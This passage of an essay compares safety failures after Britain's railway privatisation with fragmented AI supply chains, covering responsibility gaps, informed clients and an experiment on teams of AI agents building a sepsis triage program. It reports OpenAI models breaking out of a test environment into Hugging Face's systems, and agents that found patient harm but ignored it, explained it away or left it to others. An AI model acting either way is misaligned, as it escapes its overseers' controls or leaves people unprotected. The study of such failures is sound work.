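# Commercial fragmentation, speed pressure and the safety oversight of AI, with the evidence from Britain's privatised railway

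## The privatised railway and the division of AI work

Between 1994 and 1997 the British government split British Rail, the state-owned company that ran the country's trains and track, into more than 100 companies. Four serious crashes between 1997 and 2002 killed 49 people. The direct causes were familiar on railways: trains passing red signals, a cracked rail and loose nuts. Investigators also asked who had been responsible for noticing these problems, and whether dividing the work among so many companies had made them harder to notice.

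AI products now also come from a chain of companies. One company trains a model, another rents out the computers it runs on, a third may test it and a fourth builds it into something people use, and many of them are racing against competitors. Both industries therefore raise the question of whether dividing safety work among commercial parties in a hurry makes it harder for anyone to see danger coming and stop it, and if so, what repairs the damage. The railway is a useful case because the division happened at a known date and investigators then spent years studying the results. It is also disputed, because the accident statistics don't clearly show that rail travel became more dangerous after the split.

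### How the government divided British Rail

John Major's Conservative government announced its plan to privatise the railway in 1992, and Parliament passed the Railways Act in 1993. The plan aimed to create competition and had no precedent. Jupe and Funnell (2017), in *A highly successful model*, found in the government's files that one of the consultancies backing the scheme had admitted there were "no British or overseas examples" of the kind of track company it proposed. European law required a less drastic separation of infrastructure from train operations, which the French and German state railways achieved by keeping separate accounts.

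By 1997 the railway was divided mainly among four kinds of company. Railtrack owned the track and signals; the government set it up in 1994 and sold its shares to the public in 1996. Twenty-five train operating companies ran the passenger services under franchises, which are contracts to run a set of services for a fixed term, usually about seven years. Three rolling stock companies owned the trains and leased them to the operators. Thirteen infrastructure companies maintained and renewed the track for Railtrack and made heavy use of subcontractors.

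Passengers paid fares to the train operators, and the Office of Passenger Rail Franchising, the public body that awarded the franchises, topped up that income with subsidy. The operators paid rent to the rolling stock companies and track access charges to Railtrack, which paid the maintenance contractors. Railtrack was supposed to need no subsidy, so public money meant for replacing a worn rail could pass through four contracts before it reached the people doing the work. In April 1991 British Rail's chairman, Sir Bob Reid, had warned the transport secretary that the scheme would need at least 15,000 contracts.

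Safety oversight was organised differently from payments. Railtrack's Safety and Standards Directorate wrote the technical standards that every company had to meet. Each train operator also needed a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that it could control the risks of its activity. Operators submitted their safety cases to Railtrack for acceptance, so Railtrack was judging its own customers. Railtrack submitted its own safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. The supplier of a new train also had to appoint an independent Vehicle Acceptance Body to certify that the design met the standards.

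Under British Rail, the chairman of the board was ultimately accountable for safety, and every department could call on the same specialists at the Railway Technical Centre. The engineer Roger Kemp writes in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that after the railway was split up, no single person or organisation was accountable for the safety of the whole system, and that the government's transport department was the only place where responsibilities for some technical questions came together. This is an engineer's interpretation of how the system worked, and each company still had its own legal duties.

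The HSE enforced health and safety law by inspecting, investigating and prosecuting. The Rail Regulator, a separate economic regulator, licensed Railtrack and controlled the terms on which train operators could use the track. The franchising office monitored the operators' performance and paid the subsidies. A British Rail briefing note on the 1992 plan had predicted that safety standards would be hard to maintain without a single safety authority to monitor operations. The issue was still open ten years later, when the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) included a request that the HSE, the economic regulator and the franchising office's successor keep looking for conflicts between service targets and safety culture. In 2006 the economic regulator, by then the Office of Rail Regulation, took over railway safety from the HSE.

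### Four crashes and their investigators

- Southall, 19 September 1997: seven deaths. An express passed a red signal and hit a freight train. Professor John Uff led a public inquiry, which reported in 2000.
- Ladbroke Grove, 5 October 1999: 31 deaths and, as Turner (2024) records, more than 400 people injured. A Thames Trains service went through a red light and hit an express, in the summary given by The Independent. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a public inquiry, which reported in two parts in 2001.
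- Hatfield, 17 October 2000: four deaths. A rail with many fatigue cracks broke up under an express. The HSE and the British Transport Police investigated under an independent board, and the Office of Rail Regulation issued the final report in July 2006, a date the North Mymms History Project (2023) gives.
- Potters Bar, 10 May 2002: seven deaths. A train derailed on a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks; the railway inspector David Bushell (2022), in *20 years on*, puts this down to poor installation, maintenance and inspection. The HSE reported in 2003, the industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board in 2005, and an inquest in 2010.

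The reports on Southall and Ladbroke Grove are better evidence about the structure of the railway than the report on Hatfield. Southall and Ladbroke Grove had public inquiries, at which passenger representatives and other parties could question witnesses. The second part of Cullen's report dealt directly with how the industry managed and regulated safety. Hatfield had a technical and criminal investigation, and Kemp complains that the investigation's 250-page final report has almost nothing on how the railway had reached a state in which normal running was hazardous.

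There was never a public inquiry into the Potters Bar crash. Bereaved families challenged the government's refusal in the High Court, which ruled that an extended inquest would be enough. According to Cartledge's *Potters Bar derailment* (2010), the inquest opened more than eight years after the crash because prosecutors had waited for the Hatfield trial to settle the law on corporate manslaughter, and then another derailment, at Grayrigg in 2007, interrupted the preparations. The jury answered a set of questions with yes, no or don't know. It found faults in design, maintenance, training and the handling of a passenger's or driver's report of a rough ride. The industry's own inquiry had been less definite in 2005, finding no conclusive evidence of any one cause, though it thought flawed maintenance likely (Public Finance, *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar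 train crash*, 2005).

### The chain behind an AI product

An act of Parliament divided Britain's railway. The AI supply chain instead grew because companies found it efficient to specialise, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*.

The central company is the developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which trains the model. Most developers depend on others for computing power. Nvidia designs the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out data centres full of them. These platforms often also sell access to the finished model to their own customers.

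An external evaluator may examine the model before or after release. External evaluators are organisations outside the developer, such as the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, that run, supply or review evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test a model before its release, they depend on the developer for access. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use in a product or service, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant or a government department that uses the model to sort its correspondence.

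The chain can be longer than this. Cen and colleagues record that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. They also record that IBM built OpenAI's models into the platform it uses to deliver consulting services. A client harmed by a fault in the model would be dealing with IBM, which did not train it, and OpenAI might know little about how the client was using it.

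Large developers are also divided internally. A safety team typically tests the model and designs its safeguards, while a product team works on features, prices and launch dates. The two teams have different managers and are rewarded for different things. But they share a chief executive who can quickly settle disputes between them, so they are more like two departments of British Rail than like Railtrack and a contractor. Cen and colleagues map whole organisations, so this division does not appear in their data.

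The table uses data from Cen and colleagues to show how concentrated the chain is. They began with 36 model providers and collected more than 13,000 public documents, such as news reports and press releases, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between organisations that the documents described. When they checked a sample of 50 relationships by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available. The table covers established ties between companies. Its last column converts a standard index of concentration into the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score.

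| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the best-connected 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

More than 1,200 companies supply, adapt or use models in this network, but the ties are about as concentrated as if 28 companies shared them equally. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections overall. In a ranking of organisations by how far upstream they are, chip and computing suppliers are at the top, and buyers such as the US military, federal agencies and Uber are near the bottom.

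These figures are counts of documented relationships, which are only a rough measure of market power. The search started from model providers, which was bound to make them look central. Cen and colleagues suggest that weighting companies by revenue would probably show even more concentration. The bottom of the chain is probably more scattered than the table implies, though, because a small firm that adds a chatbot to its website rarely makes the news, and the researchers dropped any organisation that appeared fewer than three times. They also conclude that concentration is rising even as the number of companies grows, but the evidence for this is more mixed. The share held by the top tenth has risen since the end of 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which means the ties are spreading out.

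The railway was similar in having a single track owner at the centre and dozens of companies around it. But that owner, Railtrack, ran no passenger trains, whereas in AI the same company can operate at several points in the chain. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and puts them into its own search engine. Amazon trains models and sells cloud computing, and in 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, a rival developer. The AI industry is therefore fairly integrated at the top and highly divided further down.

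Danger can also spread from one company to another where no contract covers it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents about the incident from 18 publishers.

### Four terms, and the separate matter of ownership

Fragmentation is the division of safety-critical work among organisations or teams with separate budgets, managers and aims. In a simple case, Railtrack owned a stretch of track and a contractor inspected it.

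An interface is a point where the work or equipment of one organisation meets that of another, so that safety depends on both. The most literal example on the railway is the few square centimetres where wheel meets rail. The stress on the rail depends on the wheel's diameter, how well its profile matches the rail's, braking and acceleration, and the train's suspension. After privatisation the wheel belonged to a rolling stock company and the rail to Railtrack. Kemp describes how various parties settled these features for unrelated reasons, such as keeping down costs or improving wheelchair access, and nobody had specifically considered the resulting fatigue in the rail. Kemp also says British Rail had never managed this interface especially well, although matters got worse as it prepared for privatisation.

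Oversight is the ability of someone with authority to learn that an activity is becoming dangerous and to stop or change it in time. A track engineer has oversight if they hear about a cracked rail and can order trains to slow down. If they have to persuade another company to act, they have the information that oversight requires but not the authority to slow the trains.

Speed pressure means rewards, penalties or rivalry that give the people who decide whether work is safe to proceed a reason to avoid delay. Kemp's example comes from before privatisation, when the state-owned British Rail ordered the InterCity 225, the type of train that later derailed at Hatfield. The manufacturer had won the contract with a competitive bid, had two years to deliver and faced stiff penalties for being late. Its designers had no reason to spend time on difficult problems that the specification left out.

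Private ownership differs from all of these and can exist without fragmentation. Some of Britain's first railways let competing operators run trains on their track for a fee. Jupe and Funnell note that collisions were common and that disputes over repairs went to court, though those early collisions are weak evidence about a modern railway with proper signalling. From the late 1830s, most railway businesses owned the track and ran the trains themselves, and they remained private and integrated until nationalisation in 1948. When ministers proposed separating track from trains in the 1990s, British Rail's board argued for a private railway that kept them together. In AI, a developer that trains a model and runs its own chatbot is in much the same position as these integrated private railways.

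Fragmentation can exist under public ownership too. British Rail's last internal reorganisation, finished in 1992, divided its staff among six businesses and 27 profit centres. Railtrack was already separate from train operations during its first two years, when the state owned it. Dividing an industry does not necessarily make it dangerous, either. Kemp points to aviation, where many separate organisations manage aircraft, airports and air traffic control with a very good safety record, and concludes that safety depends on how the separation is managed.

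The government divided the railway and sold it within about three years, and all four British crashes came after Railtrack's sale, so the dates of the crashes cannot show which of the two changes mattered. The case against fragmentation has to rest on what investigators found at particular interfaces, where they could trace who knew about a danger and who had the power to act on it.

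## Responsibility at the boundaries between organisations

A responsibility gap is a risk that each of several parties can reasonably treat as another's. If a contractor skips a track inspection it was paid to do, that is an ordinary failure, because everyone knows whose job it was. In a responsibility gap, the danger can remain even when every party has done all that its contracts and rule books require.

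A responsibility gap is different from delegation. A train operator that pays a depot to service its brakes must still answer for them, so it has a reason to check them. A responsibility gap also differs from shared blame after an accident, which a court can divide among five companies years later even if none of them was watching for the danger at the time. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible responses to harm caused by AI and separates preventing harm from compensating people afterwards. Under that distinction, a responsibility gap hinders prevention, while dividing the blame helps with compensation.

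### Equipment out of use at Southall

In 1997 a Great Western Trains express from Swansea to London crashed at Southall. It carried two systems that could have helped its driver, but neither was in use. The driver missed two signals telling him to slow down and then passed a red one while a freight train was crossing the line ahead.

The older system, the Automatic Warning System, sounds a horn in the cab when the next signal is not green and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button. Staff had switched it off in the leading cab because of a fault. The newer system, Automatic Train Protection, calculates a safe speed from the signals ahead and brakes the train if the driver exceeds it. It doesn't depend on the driver's attention, so it would very probably have prevented the collision.

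Professor Uff's inquiry asked why a train could carry passengers at high speed with both systems off. The industry's rules treated the warning system as an aid to the driver and allowed a train to stay in service without it. British Rail had begun a trial of Automatic Train Protection on this route. In the mid-1990s the government accepted advice that fitting the system to the whole network would cost too much for the number of lives it would save. The new companies inherited the trial, but no rule required Great Western to run its trains with the system switched on, and some of its drivers had not been trained to use it.

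Automatic Train Protection needs equipment on both the track and the train, so the trial now depended on Railtrack, a rolling stock company and Great Western, whose drivers had to use the system. Each company could look after its own part properly while no one made sure that the whole system was running.

Uff found that, for projects of this kind, the divided railway had no framework of contracts binding all the companies involved, no authority able to instruct them, and no agreed way to share the costs. Cost sharing matters because the company that pays for a safety improvement may not be the one that benefits. Railtrack's spending on track equipment, for example, would achieve nothing if the operators left their half of the system switched off.

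Uff proposed setting up system authorities, bodies with power over a project or technology that crosses company boundaries. British Rail's board could have settled questions about these by giving an order. A system authority would restore that power for one technology at a time, without reunifying the railway. Its job would also differ from a regulator's, which is to check whether each company is meeting its own duties. At Southall, the companies could have met most of theirs with the train protection switched off.

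Automatic Train Protection is better evidence against fragmentation than the warning system, because it needed several companies to act together. A single national railway could have had the same lenient rule about the warning system, and only one operator and its depot were needed to repair it. The prosecution that followed shows that blame can do little to solve this sort of problem. In 1999 a court fined Great Western £1.5 million for breaking health and safety law, but the court could not decide who should run a train protection system with several owners.

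Railtrack's safety director argued instead that the split had made responsibility clearer. Railtrack was at the centre of the new structure, so the director had an interest in defending it, but the argument is serious. A large state organisation such as British Rail can be responsible for something without any particular manager being responsible for it. The new companies had to write down who maintained which equipment, and each operator had to produce a safety case for its own activities. A written division of duties is a real improvement, but mainly for the risks that somebody thought to include.

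### The wheel and the rail

Rolling contact fatigue, the type of damage that broke the rail at Hatfield, was a risk of this second sort. Every passing wheel stresses the rail, and under repeated heavy loads cracks grow until one is large enough for the rail to fail.

Nobody decided how much fatigue the rails should suffer, because track managers, train designers, safety authorities, pressure groups and others had separately shaped the features that produced it. Kemp calls the fatigue an emergent property, meaning that it came from the combination of these decisions rather than from any one of them. A designer's choice of suspension and a track manager's choice of rail shape could each be sensible and still crack the steel in combination.

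Under privatisation, Railtrack's technical standards were supposed to deal with such problems. Standards work well for something an inspector can measure, such as the width of a gangway, but badly when safety depends on a compromise between a dozen quantities that are hard to calculate. Engineers had traditionally met to look for what Kemp calls the "least bad compromise", but the strict commercial relationships of the new railway prevented this. According to Kemp, the independent bodies that certified new trains had a tick-box culture. They checked compliance with the specification, which did not mention fatigue.

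Kemp distinguishes controls at the design stage, which stop a hazard from arising, from controls during operation, which catch it before it does harm. Since hardly anyone had considered fatigue at the design stage, safety depended entirely on track inspection and maintenance. Maintenance teams had to cope with much more damage than the planners of privatisation had expected or budgeted for.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 relies on duty holders, organisations legally responsible for reducing the risks they control as far as is reasonably practicable. Kemp thinks this approach worked for the Grayrigg derailment, where investigators quickly traced the cause to badly maintained points. It was less help with rail fatigue, because each organisation controlled only some of the causes.

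However, it is hard to blame the split for all this. British Rail's own researchers had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s, and its engineers could meet whenever they liked, but Kemp acknowledges that the problem never appeared in British Rail's specifications for locomotives or rolling stock. The gap was therefore older than the privatised railway. The split did make it harder to close, because it removed the shared experts and left no forum where the companies could discuss a problem that belonged to all of them. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than the claim that fragmentation created the danger.

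### How far each company can see along the AI chain

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh introduced the term "accountability horizon" in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) for the limit of what a company can see along the chain of organisations that produce and use an AI system. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but may know little about the organisations beyond them, so it can't easily judge the risks it takes on from earlier suppliers or the harm its own product does further down the chain.

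*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and describes what each party tends to know. Developers know the limitations and common failures of their models, but not how people will use them. Firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose often have less technical skill than the developer, but work closer to where harm occurs. The organisation that finally uses the model understands its own business best, but may never hear about weaknesses that others found earlier.

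Reed and colleagues list three reasons why that last organisation might not learn of a risk. A supplier may know about it and keep quiet, probably for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and so not exist until someone combines them. This third case is very close to what happened between wheel and rail. Better disclosure would help with the first case but not the third, where no supplier has anything to disclose.

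This creates a problem for regulators, who normally hold a business responsible because they assume it can foresee and control the risks of its activity. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation using the AI as the main responsible party, but also give its suppliers duties according to what each contributes, knows and can prevent. Microsoft funded the research and has an interest in how regulators treat suppliers, but the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft, so the funding is a poor explanation for it.

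Some of the most direct evidence that people see risks as someone else's responsibility comes from David Widder and Dawn Nafus, who interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think the questions in ethical guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to do so. They often expected the person before or after them in the chain to deal with such things. This is a responsibility gap rather than simple carelessness, because an engineer who builds a general tool for unknown customers has some grounds for thinking this way. Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common the attitude is.

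It may also be hard to trace a fault to its source afterwards. Hopkins and colleagues count "dispersed responsibility" among the harms that AI supply chains introduce. They also note that different inputs to a model can produce the same output, so an investigator often can't reason backwards from a bad answer to a single source. After Hatfield, investigators put pieces of the broken rail back together and found the fatigue cracks. A wrong answer from a chatbot leaves nothing like that to examine unless somebody kept records of the conversation, the instructions and the version of the model.

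Most of this research is conceptual or legal. Cen and colleagues note that few studies had documented the actual relationships between organisations in the chain. The accountability horizon is a convincing description of how a risk could go unwatched, but there is little evidence on how often that leads to harm.

### A customer service assistant

In a simplified, invented example, an electricity supplier puts a chat assistant on its website. A second company developed the model that the assistant uses, and a third, a cloud platform, hosts the model. The details depend on their contracts, but the three companies would typically have roughly these powers.

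| Company | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own evaluations and the model's known weaknesses, but usually not the supplier's instructions or customers | The model, including the release of new versions |
| Platform | The amount of traffic, technical errors and what its content filters block | The hosting, the filters and how long it offers each version |
| Deployer (the electricity supplier) | Its instructions to the assistant, the conversations, customer accounts and complaints | The instructions, the assistant's access to company systems and the rules for passing a customer to staff |

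The supplier instructs the assistant to settle queries without involving staff wherever possible. Before launch, the supplier tests the assistant on several hundred typical questions, and it does well. A year later the developer releases a new version that follows instructions more closely, and the platform withdraws the old one.

A customer then writes that she is behind with her bill and has a mains-powered breathing machine at home. The old version would have passed her to a member of staff despite the instruction, but the new version follows it and gives her polite, accurate advice about payment plans. As a result, nobody marks her account as one that the supplier must not disconnect.

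Each company can reasonably defend what it did. The developer improved the model on its own tests and had never seen the supplier's instruction. The platform kept the service running, and its filters had nothing offensive to block. The supplier tested the product before launch and has changed nothing since, and its figures show that the assistant is settling more queries than before. The danger comes from combining an old instruction with a new version of the model, and none of the three companies is responsible for looking for it.

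The supplier is the obvious candidate for that job, since it can read the conversations and change the instruction. Hosted services often let customers stay on one version for a period while they test the next. A contract could require the platform to give notice of each new version and the supplier to repeat its tests. But the supplier would also need to know what to test, because a few hundred ordinary billing questions would not reveal the problem. The developer knows how the new version behaves differently, but it doesn't know that this customer exists.

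If the customer came to harm, the supplier might well be legally liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such rulings, and laws that allocate duties along the AI supply chain, give deployers a strong reason to be careful, but they don't help a deployer find out what has changed inside a model that another company controls.

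### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Nobody can rerun the privatisation of the railway to see how dividing it affects safety, but a similar comparison is possible with AI agents, which are models that can carry out tasks such as writing and running code. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of agents running on the same model.

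In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because meeting the 95% target required catching at least 27 of the 28 cases, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how far to put patients ahead of the budget.

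A single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. Anthropic, which made the models, employs two of the researchers.

On the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. The difference was 36 points on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about five on Opus 4.1 and one on Sonnet 4.6.

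The researchers tried to close the gap by changing how the teams worked. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work either, nor did requiring coders to take their concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat on two models.

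Results were better when the manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and was allowed to change any file. This was effective on three of the five models and uneven on the other two. The only reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, which the manager wrote before dividing the work.

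To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check from the records of each run whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had discovered that patients would come to harm, and whether any had then tried to fix the problem. With Mythos Preview, teams did worse on all three measures, even though any agent in a team of nine could have run a test. Agents that found a problem were also more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others are present.

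The next table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team across all five models. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. If little remains, those three behaviours account for most of the improvement.

| Arrangement | Improvement in share of sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Remainder after adjustment (percentage points) |
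|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

For the single agent, adjusting for testing and discovery alone leaves 16.8 of the 24.1 points. Most of the fall comes when the adjustment also includes attempts to fix the problem. This suggests that teams did badly more because nobody tried to fix the harm than because nobody noticed it. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious about its own part.

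The adjustment is weaker evidence than the comparison between arrangements. The researchers assigned the arrangements but only observed which agents tested or fixed things, so other differences between runs could have affected both those behaviours and the results. The model that read the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

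The results on the other tasks were less dramatic. When agents built a program to recommend news articles, teams let through more misinformation than single agents, by 12 to 17 percentage points on four models and by 3 points on Mythos Preview. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of this gap on only one model. Agents also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. The differences were mostly smaller on the other models.

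Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of agents rather than companies, so their numbers can't be applied to companies. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals. They had no separate profits to protect and no contracts they could use to avoid responsibility. Companies have both, which could make their responsibility gaps worse. But people at different companies can phone each other, remember the last accident and worry about prosecution, and the coders in the basic team could do none of these things. The experiment does show that dividing a job can be enough to create a responsibility gap, even without conflicting interests.

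The experiment's closest human equivalent is probably a group of teams inside one AI developer, where a chief executive could easily appoint a safety lead and give that person access to everyone's work. This would be much harder between companies. The safety lead in the experiment could rewrite any file, but an ordinary supply contract gives no customer that power over a supplier's product. Someone would have to create that power, as Uff wanted to do on the railway with system authorities.

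## Whether the client knows enough to judge its contractors

A customer can rarely redo its supplier's work, but it can inspect and refuse it. To do that well, it has to be an informed client, meaning that it keeps enough expertise to specify, judge and reject the work it buys.

A railway that pays a contractor to maintain its track has to know the track's condition, or it can't tell which work to order. It has to know what good work looks like, because a bad repair can come with the same paperwork as a good one. It also has to know when to refuse the work or slow the trains, even though this costs money and may later turn out to have been unnecessary. The client doesn't have to be able to do the work itself. An airline can buy its engines from another company, but it needs engineers who can read an inspection record and ground the plane.

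British Rail had employed both the people who maintained the track and the people who checked it. After privatisation, Kemp writes, Railtrack passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to its contractors. These were the same firms whose work Railtrack was supposed to judge.

### The broken rail at Hatfield

The rail that broke in October 2000 was on the Welham Green curve, just south of Hatfield on the main line from London to Leeds. Balfour Beatty, a large engineering contractor, maintained it for Railtrack. The rail broke from rolling contact fatigue, which specialists had known about for decades. On curves it often starts at the inner edge of the rail's top surface, so engineers also call it gauge corner cracking.

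The way manufacturers harden rails makes such cracks hard to manage. Kemp explains that cooling the outside first leaves the outer layer compressed and the core under tension. A crack grows slowly through the outer layer, then changes direction at the core and grows much faster until the rail breaks. An inspector may have a long time to notice small cracks but much less time to act once they are deep.

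Railtrack had several warnings. A letter from December 1999, which investigators later saw, warned that Railtrack's specification for the line was not enough to guard against this kind of fatigue. According to the North Mymms History Project, there was concern about cracking on the curve itself in late 1999, and replacing the track already seemed urgent.

The rail industry's own inquiry, led by the retired railway engineer John Mitchell, put the date earlier. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report* says the inquiry found evidence that Railtrack had known about cracks two years before the derailment. According to a leaked draft obtained by the Financial Times and described by WSWS (2001), a socialist news site, both Railtrack and Balfour Beatty had known for two years, rather than the one year they first admitted. WSWS also reported that quarterly ultrasonic tests had shown serious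 fatigue needing immediate action, and that there had been a proposal to replace the track within six months. WSWS was hostile to privatisation, but the insurance publication supports the two-year date. The leak is the only source for the six-month deadline.

Nobody had replaced the rail by 17 October 2000. An inspector had looked at it the previous week, BreakingNews.ie reported from the HSE's findings, but the Leeds express still took the curve at 115 mph. The rail broke into more than 300 pieces. The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track, but the rest of the train derailed and four people died. The buffet car hit two of the structures that hold up the overhead wires.

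The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work effectively. Kemp quotes interviews from the final report that help explain the finding against Railtrack. The manager responsible for quality standards in that part of the network told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety," although the job description listed excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety. Another Railtrack manager, whose title included the word "engineering", could not follow discussions of track work at the Hitchin depot because they were too technical.

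A quality manager without engineering knowledge could check that Balfour Beatty had filled in its inspection forms but could not judge whether the inspections were any good. This is strong evidence that Railtrack was a poor client. It doesn't fully explain the crash, though, because Railtrack already knew about the cracks at Welham Green and had a proposal to replace the rail. It seems to have lacked anyone who both understood how little time was left and had the authority to slow the trains until the new rail was in.

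Kemp is more sympathetic to Railtrack's maintenance managers, who had neither the money nor the machinery to deal with so much damaged rail. He declares an interest: he was engineering director of the company that designed the locomotive, and he later represented train builders in discussions of wheel and rail. An account that blames the industry's structure is convenient for train builders, but Kemp also gives evidence against them. The coaches on the Hatfield train had suspension more than twice as stiff, by one measure, as the previous generation's, and stiff suspension makes this kind of fatigue more likely.

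He also gives an example of a client that didn't know the state of its assets. Railways grease the edges of wheels on the approach to curves to reduce wear. After the crash, it emerged that many of the greasing devices were not working. Privatisation had left some doubt about whether the track owner or the train operator should look after them.

In 2003 prosecutors charged five managers, Balfour Beatty's maintenance company and Network Rail (as Railtrack's successor) with manslaughter and breaches of health and safety law. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the managers. In 2005 Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to the health and safety charges partway through the trial, and the jury convicted Network Rail.

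### Why Railtrack slowed the whole network

After the crash, Railtrack could not tell which of its other rails were dangerous, so it imposed more than a thousand emergency speed restrictions across the country. These severely disrupted the timetable for months.

Railtrack had no complete central record of the condition of its track, so it couldn't look up the curves most like Welham Green. Testing could not quickly supply that information. Railtrack looked for defects with ultrasound, but the HSE found that these techniques did not seem to have been developed specifically for rolling contact fatigue. They could show that one rail was in bad condition but were not reliable enough to show that all the others were sound. The remaining option was to slow trains wherever Railtrack suspected cracking, since a slower train puts less force on the rail and is less likely to kill people if it derails.

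A Commons committee found it "hard to understand" why such an extensive programme of emergency repairs was necessary if the earlier maintenance had been adequate, according to Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000). The committee concluded that Railtrack was not confident in its management of its contractors.

Some of the ignorance was not Railtrack's fault. The Independent reported that days after the crash, in an interim report presented by the chief inspector of railways, Vic Coleman, the HSE disclosed that this cracking had appeared at several sites around the country and was "yet to be fully understood". Early the next year, a minister told the House of Lords in a written answer, available on the UK Parliament website, that the HSE considered Railtrack's measures appropriate to the risk and that work to understand the cracking was continuing. An informed client would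 therefore probably have imposed some restrictions too, but with better records from the start it would have needed fewer.

The repairs and the compensation to train operators cost Railtrack hundreds of millions of pounds. In October 2001 the government put the company into administration. Railtrack had saved money by employing fewer engineers, but it saved far less than it later spent finding out about its own track in an emergency.

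### Lord Cullen's evidence on contractors

The second part of Lord Cullen's report on Ladbroke Grove (2001) describes much the same weakness across the whole railway's use of contractors, not just in the work of two managers in the wrong jobs. Contract work involved about 2,000 firms and 100,000 staff. No client could know most of those people, so Railtrack depended on audits, which found compliance of roughly 60%.

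That figure means Railtrack had poor grounds for relying on its procedures instead of inspecting the track. It does not mean that 40% of the work was dangerous, because audits usually count departures from procedure, and a missing signature can count alongside a badly fitted bolt. A client with enough engineers could have sorted the harmless lapses from the serious ones.

Cullen also heard that contractors were inspecting other contractors' work. This can be better than letting a firm inspect itself, but a firm has a reason to be lenient if a competitor will be inspecting its work in turn. Railtrack would still have needed its own people to check some of the inspections.

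The industry also did not keep proper records of working hours. A track worker could finish a night shift for one firm and begin a day shift for another, and neither the second firm nor Railtrack would know that the person was exhausted. Each employer could believe that it was respecting the limits on hours.

The evidence also covered the break-up of British Rail's research department. A contractor with a few years' work on one stretch of line had little reason to pay for long-term research into why rails crack, because most of the benefit would go to other companies. Railtrack owned all the rails, so it had the best reason to pay, but it needed staff who knew which questions to ask.

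Railtrack replied that a new form of contract had dealt with these problems. A better contract could help, for example by obliging firms to record working hours or giving Railtrack more access to their work, but it could not enable a manager with no knowledge of railway engineering to judge a cracked rail. Network Rail eventually went further and brought maintenance back in-house.

### Anthropic and the tests run by Irregular

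An AI developer becomes a client when it hires an external evaluator. Before releasing a model, developers want to know how good it is at hacking, which they can test with an exercise called capture the flag. The evaluator builds a simulated computer network containing a hidden piece of information, which the model has to break in and retrieve. The exercise is safe only if the model cannot attack real computers by mistake.

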